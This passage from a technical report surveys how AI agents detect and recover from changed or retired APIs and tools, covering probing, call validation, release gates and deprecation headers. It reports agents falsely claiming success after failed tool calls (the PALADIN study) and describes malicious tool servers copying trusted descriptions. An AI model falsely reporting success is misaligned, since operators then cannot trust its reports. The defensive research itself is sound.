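| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 88.1% |
| Replacement from a list | 97.8% | 97.2% | 22.8% | 99.2% |

Lin and colleagues prefer AdaLoRA-L because it more often gets the parameters right. On the original code, which they had also used to train the edit, 63.9% of its lines matched the reference exactly, compared with 22.8% for replacement. On different code, which is closer to real use, replacement did at least as well on every measure in the table for all three models. Exact matching is strict, since a correct line can use other variable names, but it is equally strict for both remedies.

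Replacement also has drawbacks. The program has to wait for the complete answer before showing anything, each correction requires another run of the model, and someone must maintain the list. The arguments may also still be wrong after the new name is inserted. For example, `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes its arguments in a different order from the function it replaced.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied model editing to web services in *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*. Their system, EvoRec, recommends services for a request, such as flight, hotel and transport services for a trip. When the services changed, it outperformed fine-tuned models by 22.3%. Besides editing the model's weights, EvoRec puts retrieved examples into the prompt and prevents the model from writing any service name missing from a catalogue. Someone still has to keep that catalogue current. Fan and colleagues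 also warn that frequent edits can make a model unstable and let errors accumulate.

### Weights or documents

The best argument for changing the weights is that the agent then needs no lookup. With documentation, the agent may leave a page unread, a search may return the wrong page, and the prompt grows. Vercel's unused skill and the retrieval losses in NovelAPIBench illustrate these weaknesses. Editing the model therefore suits a company that runs its own small model to complete code as programmers type, because every lookup would add a delay.

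Supplying documentation is faster and easier to control than updating the model. An operator can change a page on the day a provider announces a new interface, check its exact wording and undo the change if it is wrong. Operators can also supply documentation to a model that they rent and cannot edit. Two projects pinned to different versions of a library can use different pages, whereas a single edit to the model would give both projects the same call.

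Training can also make a model better at using documents. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on some functions and tested it on 348 tasks about others:

| Method | Solved without documentation | Solved with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT, fine-tuning for use with retrieved documents | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| GRACE (editing) | 0.3% | 70.1% |
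| MEMIT (editing) | 1.7% | 72.1% |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA (editing) | 1.1% | 75.6% |

Fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing about functions it had not seen, but it raised success by up to 14 points when the model was given documentation. The fine-tuned models chose the right function more often and fitted it better into the surrounding code. They also seldom wrote their own substitute for the function, which the original model did in 6.9% of tasks.

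The low scores for editing in this table understate what editing can do, because the test functions were not among those used for the updates. Lin and colleagues tested edits on the targeted functions and got far better results. Direct comparisons over a long series of changes are even rarer. Liu, Cao and Li note in *RAG or Learning?* that researchers rarely evaluate retrieval, editing and fine-tuning on knowledge that changes in its real order over time.

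For agents that call many outside services, supplying documentation is usually more practical than updating the model, because the facts about those services change at different times and often concern small providers. The results so far favour a short text in the prompt with a working example, the full list of parameters and an explicit note of what changed. Having the model check its call against that text before sending it may catch further mistakes, though the evidence for this comes from older models writing library code.

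## Trials of checks made at the call and after it

An agent with current documentation can still write a wrong call, and the documentation can be wrong too. The software around the agent can catch some of these errors by probing a tool before the agent uses it, validating each call before sending it, or verifying the effect afterwards. Kraishan's prompt instruction to check every result made no measurable difference. Most of the trials below put the check into code, where the model cannot skip it.

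A probe compares a tool's present answers with its earlier ones. Validation compares a call with the schema, and verification compares the outcome with what the user wanted. Each of them misses some changes:

| Change | Probe before use | Validation of the call | Verification of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field gets a new name | Visible if a stored probe uses the field | Visible | Visible |
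| An optional field gets a new name and the service ignores the old one | Visible if a stored probe uses the field | Visible only if the schema forbids unknown fields | Visible if the agent reads the record back |
| Temperatures switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit | Visible if a probe asks about a past date | Invisible | Visible only with a second source |
| New repositories become public by default | Visible only in a test account, since the probe creates a repository | Invisible if the call relies on the default | Visible, but only after publication |
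| The API closes and a wrapper returns an empty list | Visible if the stored answer was not empty | Invisible | Visible on the platform's website |

### Probing a tool before use

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, designed a probe to catch a malicious provider who copies a trusted tool's description but returns different answers. The same comparison can detect an ordinary change behind an unchanged definition, which a checksum of the definition cannot. It works as follows:

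1. When an operator first approves a tool, the software generates test calls from its schema, using the smallest and largest allowed values, for example, and stores the answers. In the trial it stored up to 512 per tool.
2. It removes details that differ every time, such as timestamps and request numbers.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, the software picks some of the stored calls at random and sends them again.
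4. It scores the difference between each new answer and the stored one from 0 to 1. If the average is too high, it refuses the tool.

The threshold allows for an unlucky choice of probes. With *m* probes and a 5% error rate, a tool passes if its average difference is at most

s + √(ln 40 / 2m)

where *s* is how much the tool's answers already varied at approval. For a tool that always answers the same way, *s* is 0, and the threshold is 0.24 with 32 probes and 0.06 with 512. If every changed answer counts as 1, a 32-probe check refuses the tool only when at least eight answers have changed. With a single probe the threshold is 1.36, higher than any possible score, so the tool passes whatever it returns. Detecting a change that affects half as many answers takes about four times as many probes.

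The researchers tested the method on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark that runs agents on live MCP servers. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B and had tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In some runs, they replaced the servers with altered copies that had the same descriptions but returned some wrong results. They then sent every call to the original server as well, and counted a call as corrupted if the agent had received a value that the original would not return.

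| With altered servers | No probes | Up to 512 probes, partial scores | Up to 32 probes, any difference counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted calls | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 | 22 of 1,138 |
| Tasks with a corrupted call | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Probe calls | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

The strict comparison needed far fewer probes because these tools are mostly calculators, which should return the same answer every time. A change in one field of a long reply has little effect on a partial score. Strict scoring would work less well for a search tool, because its results vary even when the tool hasn't changed, so *s* would be high. The researchers chose the setting with fewer probes after seeing earlier results, so it still needs a new test.

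MCP-Bench's own grader marked every task as successful, whether or not the servers had been altered. An operator who watched only the success rate would not have noticed the wrong values.

All of the corruption that survived in both probed runs came from two tools. One computes the determinant of a matrix that the agent has already stored under a name. The generated probes used invented names, so the original and the altered tool both reported that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts units in batches, and its schema yielded only seven different probes, none of which tested an altered conversion. More probes of the same kind would not have helped, but calls taken from the agent's past work might, because they use names and values that matter to the task.

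Tools that keep state between calls can fail a check even when they are genuine. A counter, for example, returns a higher number each time anyone calls it, so in one test the software refused even the genuine tool until the researchers used a fresh copy of the server for each check. A booking or payment service needs a test account for the same reason, and not every provider offers one.

### What repeated probes found on public servers

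To see how real tools change, Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded the outputs of 59 read-only tools on 16 public MCP servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although no server's recorded version changed.

Three of the seven tools report the weather, so their answers were expected to change. A fourth, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, drifted steadily, with a difference score of 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55. Two other tools on the same server did not change. The last three of the seven changed after the same server versions were reinstalled. Those servers depend on a validation library whose version their developers had not pinned, and the reinstallation evidently brought in a release that words its error messages differently.

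Seven of 59 is about 12% in eleven weeks, but this is a poor estimate of how often tools break. New weather data and reworded error messages would rarely make an agent's call wrong. But ten of the tools returned an error to every probe from the start, so the probes would have missed any change in their useful answers. Kamiński and colleagues repeated calls from completed tasks and found different results far more often.

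The researchers later applied the strict 32-probe rule to the final round of answers. It accepted 55 of the 59 tools, but refused only three of the seven that had changed. Of the four changed tools it accepted, three had a single stored probe and could not fail, and the fourth varied too much for the threshold to have any effect. The rule also refused one unchanged tool because of a timeout.

### Validating and repairing the call

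Validation needs no record of earlier answers, only the current schema. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tests a program called SchemaShield-Lite, which handles each call in this order:

1. The model writes a call.
2. A validator checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. A valid call goes out unchanged.
3. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the tools on offer.
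4. If the call is still invalid, the model gets it back with a list of the specific errors and a short card showing the tool's current fields and their types. It then rewrites the call once.

In the calendar example, the validator would report that `guests` is missing, and the model could move the names from `attendees` to `guests`. This works only if the schema marks `guests` as required or forbids unknown fields.

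The researchers tested SchemaShield-Lite on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations that lead to a tool call, and 200 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They altered the tool definitions in these tasks by adding outdated examples to descriptions, renaming parameters and including distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions. SchemaShield-Lite raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 71.7% to 81.3% on the DICE-BENCH tasks and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the Berkeley tasks. It did not make any of the model's correct calls wrong.

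A second attempt alone achieved little, as separate runs showed:

| Second attempt | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The specific error report therefore seems to matter more than the extra try. But some of the gain is unrelated to changed interfaces. With the original definitions, the model had also got wrong 10 of the 29 answers that the program corrected on DICE-BENCH, and 12 of the 45 it corrected on the Berkeley tasks.

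Distractors accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. On DICE-BENCH, adding one distractor lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while outdated examples lowered it by 1.3 and renamed parameters by 0.7, or about two tasks in 300. All three changes together lowered it by 5.0 points. An operator who adds ten tools to an agent may therefore reduce its accuracy more than a provider who renames a field.

The small effect of renaming is consistent with the calendar case, because here the model had no earlier calls to copy. SchemaShield-Lite has not yet been tested on an agent with a call history like the calendar agent's.

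A call whose meaning has changed still passes validation. The researchers deliberately kept the meaning of every tool the same, so their trial did not test this. Even so, 22 of the 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of the 84 on the Berkeley tasks were valid, and the program left them unchanged. If a provider switches from minutes to seconds, every affected call could be valid but wrong.

Results also depended on the model. On the Berkeley tasks, the larger Qwen3.5-35B improved from 63.5% to 84.5%. Llama-4-Scout started at the same score but reached only 66.5%, because it often failed to name any tool even when asked again. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.5 points to the altered definitions and regained 2.0, a difference that could be chance. Current frontier models may have even less to gain from this repair.

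Showing the model the short card in its first prompt may be a remedy that takes less computation. On the Berkeley tasks, this raised accuracy from 64.0% to 81.0% without any repair. In that series of runs, the researchers supplied the correct tool for the repair step, so the card may have revealed part of the answer.

### Recovering when the service returns an error

A valid call can still fail because an endpoint has moved or a permission has lapsed. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to recover from such errors. They inserted failures into recorded runs from ToolBench and had GPT-5 write the recovery steps, producing more than 50,000 training examples. When the trained agent encounters an error during use, the software also finds the most similar of 55 or more stored failures and gives the agent the recommended response.

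After a 404, the agent should check the address and, if it is correct, assume the resource is unavailable and try another tool. This rule suits a removed endpoint well, as long as a substitute exists. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and report this. After a server error, it should retry with increasing waits and give up after three or four attempts.

The researchers compared PALADIN with the untrained model and with their version of CRITIC, in which a second model reviews each call and picks a remedy from a prepared list. These are the shares of failures from which each agent recovered:

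| Model | Untrained | CRITIC | PALADIN without stored failures | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Without the stored failures, the trained agents recovered less often than CRITIC, which had a list of remedies but no such training. It may therefore be better to start with a written list of responses to common errors than with training. In Bench2Robust, written guidance also helped a small model more than training did.

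PALADIN also reduced false reports of success. After a failure, the Gemma model falsely reported success 71% of the time without PALADIN training and 17% with it. With the training, Gemma took about one more step per task (3.2 instead of 2.1), while the Qwen model took slightly fewer steps than before.

The figures probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 simulated the tools, assigned the errors, wrote the training examples and graded the results against a guide to the expected recovery, so an agent scores well partly by doing what GPT-5 would do. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that the method works on kinds of error absent from its training examples, but they give the same recovery rates for that test as for the main one, which makes the claim hard to assess. They assume throughout that the documentation is accurate.

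The training cannot help where no error reaches the agent, as in the theatre example.

### Testing a repaired program before release

When an API changes, an operator may ask a coding agent to repair a program that uses it. The repaired program then goes through a release gate, a check it must pass before it goes into use. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how many wrong repairs pass such a gate.

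The researchers built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Models could choose repairs only from a menu of documented code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair, not just those a model picked. They used hidden tests to determine which repairs were correct.

With only typical inputs, the gate released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The researchers then added one edge input per task, an unusual input written from the release note to trigger the documented change. With it, the gate released 6.5% of the wrong repairs and still blocked only 1.0% of the correct ones. On 15 changes that the researchers had not used in an earlier study, the share of wrong repairs released fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

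The 41.0% figure depends on the menu and is not an estimate of how often wrong repairs reach real users. With a larger menu, checks on typical inputs let through only 27.8% of the wrong repairs, because many of the new fragments failed in obvious ways. The edge input was about as effective as before and reduced the share to 4.5%.

### A worked example: ledger totals

One of the tasks concerns Python's `sum()` function. Computers store most decimal fractions, such as 0.1, only approximately, so adding many of them builds up a tiny error. Python 3.12 made `sum()` more accurate, so its totals may differ from those calculated with an older version and saved in a ledger. A program that checks for an exact match will then report a discrepancy.

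The payments and repairs below are constructed to show how the gate works. The repaired program must reproduce the old totals:

| Program | Typical input: 1.50, 2.25 | Edge input: ten payments of 0.10 | Hidden test: 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program in old Python | 3.75 | 0.9999999999999999 | 0.6 |
| No repair | 3.75 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Round the total to cents | 3.75 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sort the payments, then add them one by one | 3.75 | 0.9999999999999999 | 0.6000000000000001 |
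| Add the payments one by one in their original order | 3.75 | 0.9999999999999999 | 0.6 |

All of these programs pass on the typical input, including the unrepaired one. The edge input exposes the first two wrong versions but not the one that sorts, because ten equal payments look the same in any order. Only the hidden test reveals that fault. A single edge input checks one point in the range of values that a change affects. Inputs on either side of a documented limit, or in a different order, cover more of that range.

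To a reader, 1.0 is the better total, and the old one is "correct" here only because the ledger depends on it. Someone has to decide which old results must be preserved, and the study suggests not leaving this to the model that writes the tests. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, wrote up to three inputs per task from the release note without seeing the program or the menu. Its inputs cut the released share to 7.0%, almost as low as the researchers' own inputs did. When the researchers kept only the inputs for which the model had said the old output was still required, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model had marked many of the most revealing inputs as irrelevant.

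### Whole programs and web services

In a further test, three models wrote complete programs. The passing rates here cover wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input:

| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Also passed the edge input | Wrong releases per attempt, before and after adding the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0% and 2.9% |
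| qwen3.6-35b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6% and 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2% and 5.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but the edge input caught a much smaller share of them, 48.1% compared with 71.3%. This difference could be chance, because there were only 23 programs, concentrated in nine documented changes. If the pattern holds, a simple gate is least likely to stop the rare mistakes of a stronger model. In this small sample, GPT-5.6-luna had the highest rate of wrong releases with the edge input in place, partly because 30% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were unusable and never reached the gate.

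The models also wrote tests for their own programs, but these tests rejected 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's correct programs and 65% of gpt-oss-20b's because the models had predicted the wrong output. Running the old program in the old version avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to predict the output.

The study does not cover web APIs, where an operator usually has no old version to run for comparison. The closest substitute is a set of calls and replies recorded before the change, like the one ProbeID keeps. An operator may still have time to record these after a provider announces a shutdown, but cannot record them after an unannounced change.

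Chen, Zhu and colleagues report an earlier, exploratory test with simulated web services. Three of six repaired tasks returned all the expected fields but failed the benchmark's own check. Each required a new login, but the repaired program reused an old access token, which the simulated service accepted. A gate that checks only for a complete answer would have released all three.

The usual way for an agent to verify an action on a live service is to read the result back, and none of these four studies measures how much that helps.

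### Costs, false alarms and shared blind spots

| Check | Cost in the trial | False alarms or harm | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeID, up to 32 probes | About 7 probes for each call the task needed, plus 152,348 calls to set up 77 tools | No refusal in 278 checks of unaltered tools | Trusted answers from the past |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 33% to 47% more tokens and about 3.5 seconds per request | No correct call spoiled | An accurate current schema |
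| Release gate with an edge input | One more test input per task | 1.0% of correct repairs blocked | A release note and the old version |

The false alarm figures were measured under favourable conditions. ProbeID's 278 checks involved tools that mostly give fixed answers, and a legitimate update would also trigger a refusal until someone recorded new answers. GPT-5.6-luna's test inputs raised the share of correct repairs that were blocked to about 4% on the larger menu.

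Probing before every call is hard to justify for a stable service. At one cent per call, 32 probes cost 32 cents. If the agent's knowledge is a year old and the service breaks every five years, the rule for when a check is worthwhile justifies the probes only if a wrong call would lose about $2 or more. Running the probes on a schedule and sharing the results spreads the cost across all the agents that use the tool. Validation is practical for every call because the model does extra work only when a call is invalid.

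Combining checks helps less than their separate success rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same faults. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested 297 wrong programs built to match the old output on typical inputs. The researchers' edge input missed 31 of them, and GPT-5.6-luna's inputs missed 24. Ten programs passed both checks, compared with about 2.5 expected if the misses were independent.

Both sets of inputs came from the same release notes, which probably explains some of the overlap. ProbeID's test calls and SchemaShield-Lite's validator also share a starting point, the schema, so both would probably miss the unrecognized `vice_president` in the people-search service that Li and colleagues queried. Running a query with a known answer or checking the provider's website is more likely to expose what the schema leaves out, because each draws on a different source.

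## Standards and working practices for noticing change

Standards bodies and practitioners have described many ways to notice that a service has changed, but their documents contain few measurements of how well these methods work. A provider can include notice of a change in its replies or send it to the software around the agent. Operators have to look for unannounced changes themselves.

### Shutdown dates in the reply

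An HTTP reply has headers, short lines of information that come before the content. Two headers concern the end of an interface. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025; RFC 9745) defines a header for the past or future date on which a provider deprecates an address. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019; RFC 8594) defines a header for the date on which the provider expects the address to stop responding.

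If the theatre's platform had sent both headers, its reply to the agent on March 17 might have looked like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Tue, 17 Mar 2026 18:00:00 GMT
Content-Type: application/json
Deprecation: @1773619200
Sunset: Thu, 30 Apr 2026 23:59:59 GMT
Link: </api-shutdown>; rel="sunset"; type="text/html"
```

{"replies": [{"notice": 118, "text": "Is there an interval?"}]}
```

The number after the @ sign is March 16, 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The Sunset header uses an older date format, and the link leads to a page about the shutdown. The call succeeds and the list of replies is correct, because deprecation does not change how an address behaves.

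The model will not see any of this if the wrapper passes on only the content. For the agent and its operator to learn of the shutdown, the wrapper has to do four things:

1. Read the headers of every reply, including successful ones.
2. Recognise non-standard forms. Zuplo's *Understanding The HTTP Deprecation Header* (2024) describes providers that send the word `true` or an ordinary date in the Deprecation header.
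3. Add a plain sentence to the tool result, such as "The platform plans to close this API on April 30, 2026."
4. Send the same message to the operator, because the agent usually cannot replace its own tool.

The wrapper should not follow migration instructions automatically. Wilde warns that a linked page may direct callers to new addresses, so callers must verify that the information is authentic before acting on it. Otherwise, an attacker could easily redirect the agent to a malicious server.

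A shutdown date is also only a hint, because the provider may move or withdraw it. Wilde notes that the definitive test is to call the address. The provider may also send the header only from the API's home page but intend it for the whole API, so a wrapper that never requests the home page will miss the notice.

Few providers seem to use the Deprecation or Sunset headers. In the catalogue of API specifications behind API Evangelist's *Versioning & Lifecycle*, three providers declare Deprecation and six declare Sunset, while 122 declare `x-v`, which selects an API version and is required by Australian law. The catalogue covers only published specifications, so it misses providers that send a header without declaring it. Still, an operator can't assume an API will stay open just because it sends no warning.

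Some organisations require both headers. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *version deprecation* standard requires API teams to send them from any deprecated API. It recommends a notice period of at least six months, during which teams should check that callers are moving away from the API.

### Status codes and version numbers

After a shutdown, a provider can use the status code to distinguish a permanent closure from other errors. According to MDN's *410 Gone*, code 410 means that an address is no longer available, probably for good, so callers should not repeat the request. A provider that does not know whether the closure is permanent should send 404, "not found", which can also mean that the caller mistyped the address.

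Developers can't always tell from a 404 error why a request failed. In the forum thread *API Access to Public Events Returning 404 NOT_FOUND*, users of the ticketing service Eventbrite were still asking in July 2025 why they could not search public events. Another user replied that Eventbrite had removed that feature in 2019.

A wrapper that reacts only to HTTP 410 will miss other ways of losing access. For example, the events platform Meetup requires a paid subscription for API access, and when the subscription lapses, calls return authentication errors such as 401. The fix is to renew the subscription rather than find another platform, so the wrapper should pass on the exact code.

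Many providers also put a version number in the URL, such as `/v1/`, and publish incompatible changes under `/v2/`. Old calls then keep working until the provider shuts down version 1. But versioning protects callers only from changes the provider considers incompatible.

An October 2026 entry in Luma's *Changelog* describes a change to how the events platform's API rejects events submitted to a calendar. Every rejection used to send the submitter an email. Now Luma sends one only if the call includes a message or sets `notify_submitter` to true. An agent that makes the old call still gets the event rejected, but the submitter may never hear about it. The address still begins with `/v1/`, and the old call still passes validation. An operator could find the change by reading the changelog, or by rejecting a test event and checking for the email.

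### MCP's notice that a tool list has changed

An MCP server can notify a client when its list of tools changes. Since the revision of July 28, 2026, the client has to ask for these notices. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The client opens a lasting connection and requests notices about tools.
2. The server confirms which kinds of notice it will send.
3. When the list changes, the server sends a short notice that does not describe the change.
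4. The client fetches the list again and gives the model the new definitions.

A notice that the tool list has changed overrides the time to live (TTL) of the client's stored copy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client that receives a notice two minutes into a five-minute TTL should treat its copy as stale at once. The client may also fetch the list before the TTL expires if a call fails because the tool is missing or its parameters are invalid, which gives a client that missed a notice another chance to correct its list.

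If the new fetch fails, however, the client may keep using the old list. This is sensible during a brief outage, but after a permanent shutdown the client could still offer the model tools that no longer exist.

Some clients have ignored the notices. *Dictator*, an MCP server for checking text and code, offers only a set-up tool at first and adds the others after set-up. Its developer reports in *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* that the server sent a notice after set-up, but Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did not fetch the new list. The model detected that the tools were missing and ran the program from the command line instead. The developer had to reconnect manually to make the tools appear.

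Claude Code has handled the notice since version 2.1.0, according to a February 2026 update. A feature request on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, reports the same fault in Cursor's command-line agent. Both accounts come from individual users and describe particular versions, so operators should test their own client by adding a harmless tool during a session.

Even a working client is notified only of changes to the tool list. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library, developers should send a notice themselves when tools change for a reason the library cannot detect. If the platform behind `list_replies` closes, the tool's name, description and schema stay the same, so the server has no new list to announce unless its developer has written code to detect the closure and withdraw the tool.

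The July revision also introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That rule covers only features of the protocol itself, so the developer of a weather server, for example, can still rename or delete a tool at any time.

### Can a provider warn an agent?

Two posts on tianpan.co argue that the usual deprecation notices no longer work. According to one, *You Can't Email a Changelog to a Model*, deprecation depends on a person reading an email, scheduling the work and changing the code. A model does not receive the email, and a changelog entry does not by itself reach the tool definitions, retrieved pages or training data the model relies on.

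The post recommends changing what the model receives. The provider or operator can remove the old tool from the list, or return an error that identifies the replacement call and its parameters. A server can also temporarily translate old calls into new ones. In the calendar case, it would store the names sent as `attendees` under `guests`.

Translation prevents the immediate failure, but the agent's stale belief remains. Its notes will still list `attendees` as the correct name, and the call will fail when the provider stops translating. An explicit error corrects the agent sooner, but one call fails. A provider could combine the two by accepting the old name and adding a warning to the result.

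A second post, tianpan.co's *Deprecating an API When Your Biggest Client Is a Prompt*, predicts that closing an API will increase traffic because agents retry and guess at alternatives, but it gives no measurements. In Kraishan's experiment, agents took about one and a half extra steps after finding a tool missing, which suggests a moderate increase per task. The total could be large if thousands of agents start every run with the same outdated assumption.

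The best reply to both posts is that an agent has an operator who can be notified. Someone wrote or installed its tools, and for most commercial APIs someone registered for an access key and left an email address. The theatre's platform did write to the developer, but the notice failed because nobody read the mailbox. *You Can't Email a Changelog to a Model* accepts that the agent's owner may read a notice, but argues that owners often don't know which APIs their agents call.

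That objection is strongest when several parties stand between the provider and the agent. The provider may know only the server's author if an operator installs someone else's MCP server, and may not know any of its users if the API needs no key. Notices inside the reply are then the only direct channel, which supports the rule in API Evangelist's *Deprecation Sunset Headers* that every deprecated operation must send both headers. But someone must also write code to read the headers, and an operator who never learns which services the agent uses is unlikely to have done so.

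### What an operator can do

Operators can track what an agent depends on by keeping an inventory of its APIs, MCP servers and models. Each entry should include the version in use, the person responsible, the address where the provider sends notices and any shutdown date. A shared mailbox is safer for notices than a personal one, since the person may leave. Someone also has to review the inventory. An operator who reviewed it monthly would have learned of Microsoft's 91-day notice for the Bing APIs about two months before the shutdown.

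Pinning a version does not keep the service behind it open, so the inventory should give each pinned version an end date too.

A scheduled test call sends the live service a query with a known answer. A contract test checks that a reply has the fields, types and meanings that the agent's tools rely on. Teams can run contract tests whenever they change their own code, or against a recorded reply to save a network request, but to detect a change at the provider, a test has to call the real service on a schedule. The theatre's code did not change after January, so tests triggered by code changes would not have run, and a test against a reply recorded in January would have kept passing.

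When the correct result isn't known in advance, an operator can set an alarm for suspicious patterns, such as the theatre's run of empty lists. If the alarm is set for silences that would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring when nothing is wrong, it can't go off until about seven replies were due. The theatre would reach that point on the second empty evening, but a smaller theatre that averages one reply every two days would need two weeks.

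A result that never changes can be just as suspicious. If a search returns the same total with and without a filter, the service probably ignored the filter. This happened with the people-search service when the company size was written incorrectly.

The wrapper should pass errors on in a form the model can use. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool can report a failed API request as a result marked as an error, with text for the model. For example, `list_replies` could return "The platform returned 410 (Gone). The number of replies is unknown." The specification also allows a schema for results. A schema that required the platform's status code and the time of the request would reject a bare empty list, although a careless wrapper could still fill in a false code.

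Before an irreversible action, the client should ask a person to confirm. The specification recommends this for sensitive operations and advises clients to show the person the inputs. The Amazon case suggests that approval adds little if the approver relies on the same outdated information as the agent. A useful prompt would therefore also show where each important fact came from and when the agent last checked it, for example, "Fare $300, read from the airline at 10:58."

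The agent also needs a rule for services that have been removed. After a 410 response, it should stop using the tool, finish any work that does not depend on it and report what it could not do. In ToolMaze, such instructions helped, but most models still failed most tasks that had no substitute tool. The harness can enforce part of the rule by withdrawing the tool until a person restores it. It can also block any new note based on the failed call, such as the theatre agent's conclusion that summer notices draw no replies.

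### Defending the event-posting agent

The following table shows how these measures apply to the theatre, assuming that the platform announced the shutdown on March 16 and, for the first row, that it also sent the headers.

| Measure | When it would have revealed the shutdown | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper reads the headers | March 16, at the evening run | A shutdown without headers |
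| Review of the inventory and its mailbox on the first of each month | April 1 | A change that the provider does not announce |
| Wrapper passes errors on | May 1 | An empty list with status 200 |
| Nightly request for the April notice with fourteen replies | May 1 | A fault that affects only new notices |
| Alarm after two days without replies | May 2 | The loss of only some replies |
| Weekly test post | By May 8 | A fault that affects only reading |
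| Monthly look at the website | By the end of May | Anything since the last look |
| MCP notice, pinned version or confirmation before posting | Never | The whole failure, because the tool list and wrapper stayed the same and the agent only read |

The headers and the mailbox would have given the theatre about a month or more to find another platform. The other measures detect the failure only after it has begun, so someone would have had to answer replies on the website until the developer built a new tool. Even the weekly test post, though, would have cut the estimated sales lost before discovery from $880 over 44 days to about $140.

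Passing errors on should come first, because it takes a few lines of code and then works every evening without further attention. It would also have revealed a lapsed subscription or a revoked key. The nightly request detects when the platform has closed its database but keeps returning empty lists with status 200. Reading the mailbox can give advance warning, which the other two practices cannot.

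Suppose the platform had instead grouped replies into threads and returned only the first reply in each. The status would be 200 and most evenings would still bring a few replies, so neither the error message nor the alarm on empty days would reveal the change. But the April notice might return five replies instead of fourteen. The stricter test for all fourteen would then fail and reveal the change, while a test for "at least one reply" would pass.

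The stricter test also has a weakness, because a visitor may delete a reply. The theatre could post a test notice, have staff write the replies and close it to everyone else. It could also compare the tool's reply count with the website's once a month, which would catch faults that affect only new notices.

### What the practices cost

Running checks before an action delays it, and a request for confirmation can delay it until someone is available to respond. To limit these delays, the theatre could let its agent read replies and post ordinary notices without approval, but require approval before it cancels an event. Scheduled tests don't delay the agent because they run separately from its work, but a change can go unnoticed between tests.

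Warnings also use tokens. If a wrapper adds a 30-token deprecation warning to every result and an agent makes 200 calls in one run, the warnings take up 6,000 tokens of the context by the end. If the harness resends the whole context at each step, the model processes about 600,000 tokens of warnings during the run. Stating the warning once per run avoids nearly all of this.

False alarms take up people's time and lead them to ignore real ones. If the theatre's alarm went off after one empty evening instead of two, it would reveal the shutdown a day earlier but cause about one false alarm a year. An operator who tests 30 services every day, each with a 1% chance of a temporary outage that day, will get about 110 false alarms a year. Repeating a failed test before alerting anyone would reduce that to about one if the second result were independent of the first. Outages often last for hours,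 so the operator should wait long enough for a short one to end before testing again.

Every safeguard can itself go out of date. The inventory may omit a tool that a colleague added last week. A known answer may become wrong because of a legitimate change, and a wrapper written to recognise `Deprecation: true` may fail to parse the date that the standard uses. MCP's July revision replaced the older connection for change notices with the new subscription (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that adopts the revision but never subscribes will receive no notices and no error explaining why.

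A monitor can also fail unnoticed. If the theatre's nightly test stops running, the manager receives no alarm, just as when the test passes. The test should send a short message after every successful run, and a separate program should raise the alarm if that message does not arrive. Once or twice a year, the developer can also point the test at an address that returns HTTP 410 and check that someone receives the warning.
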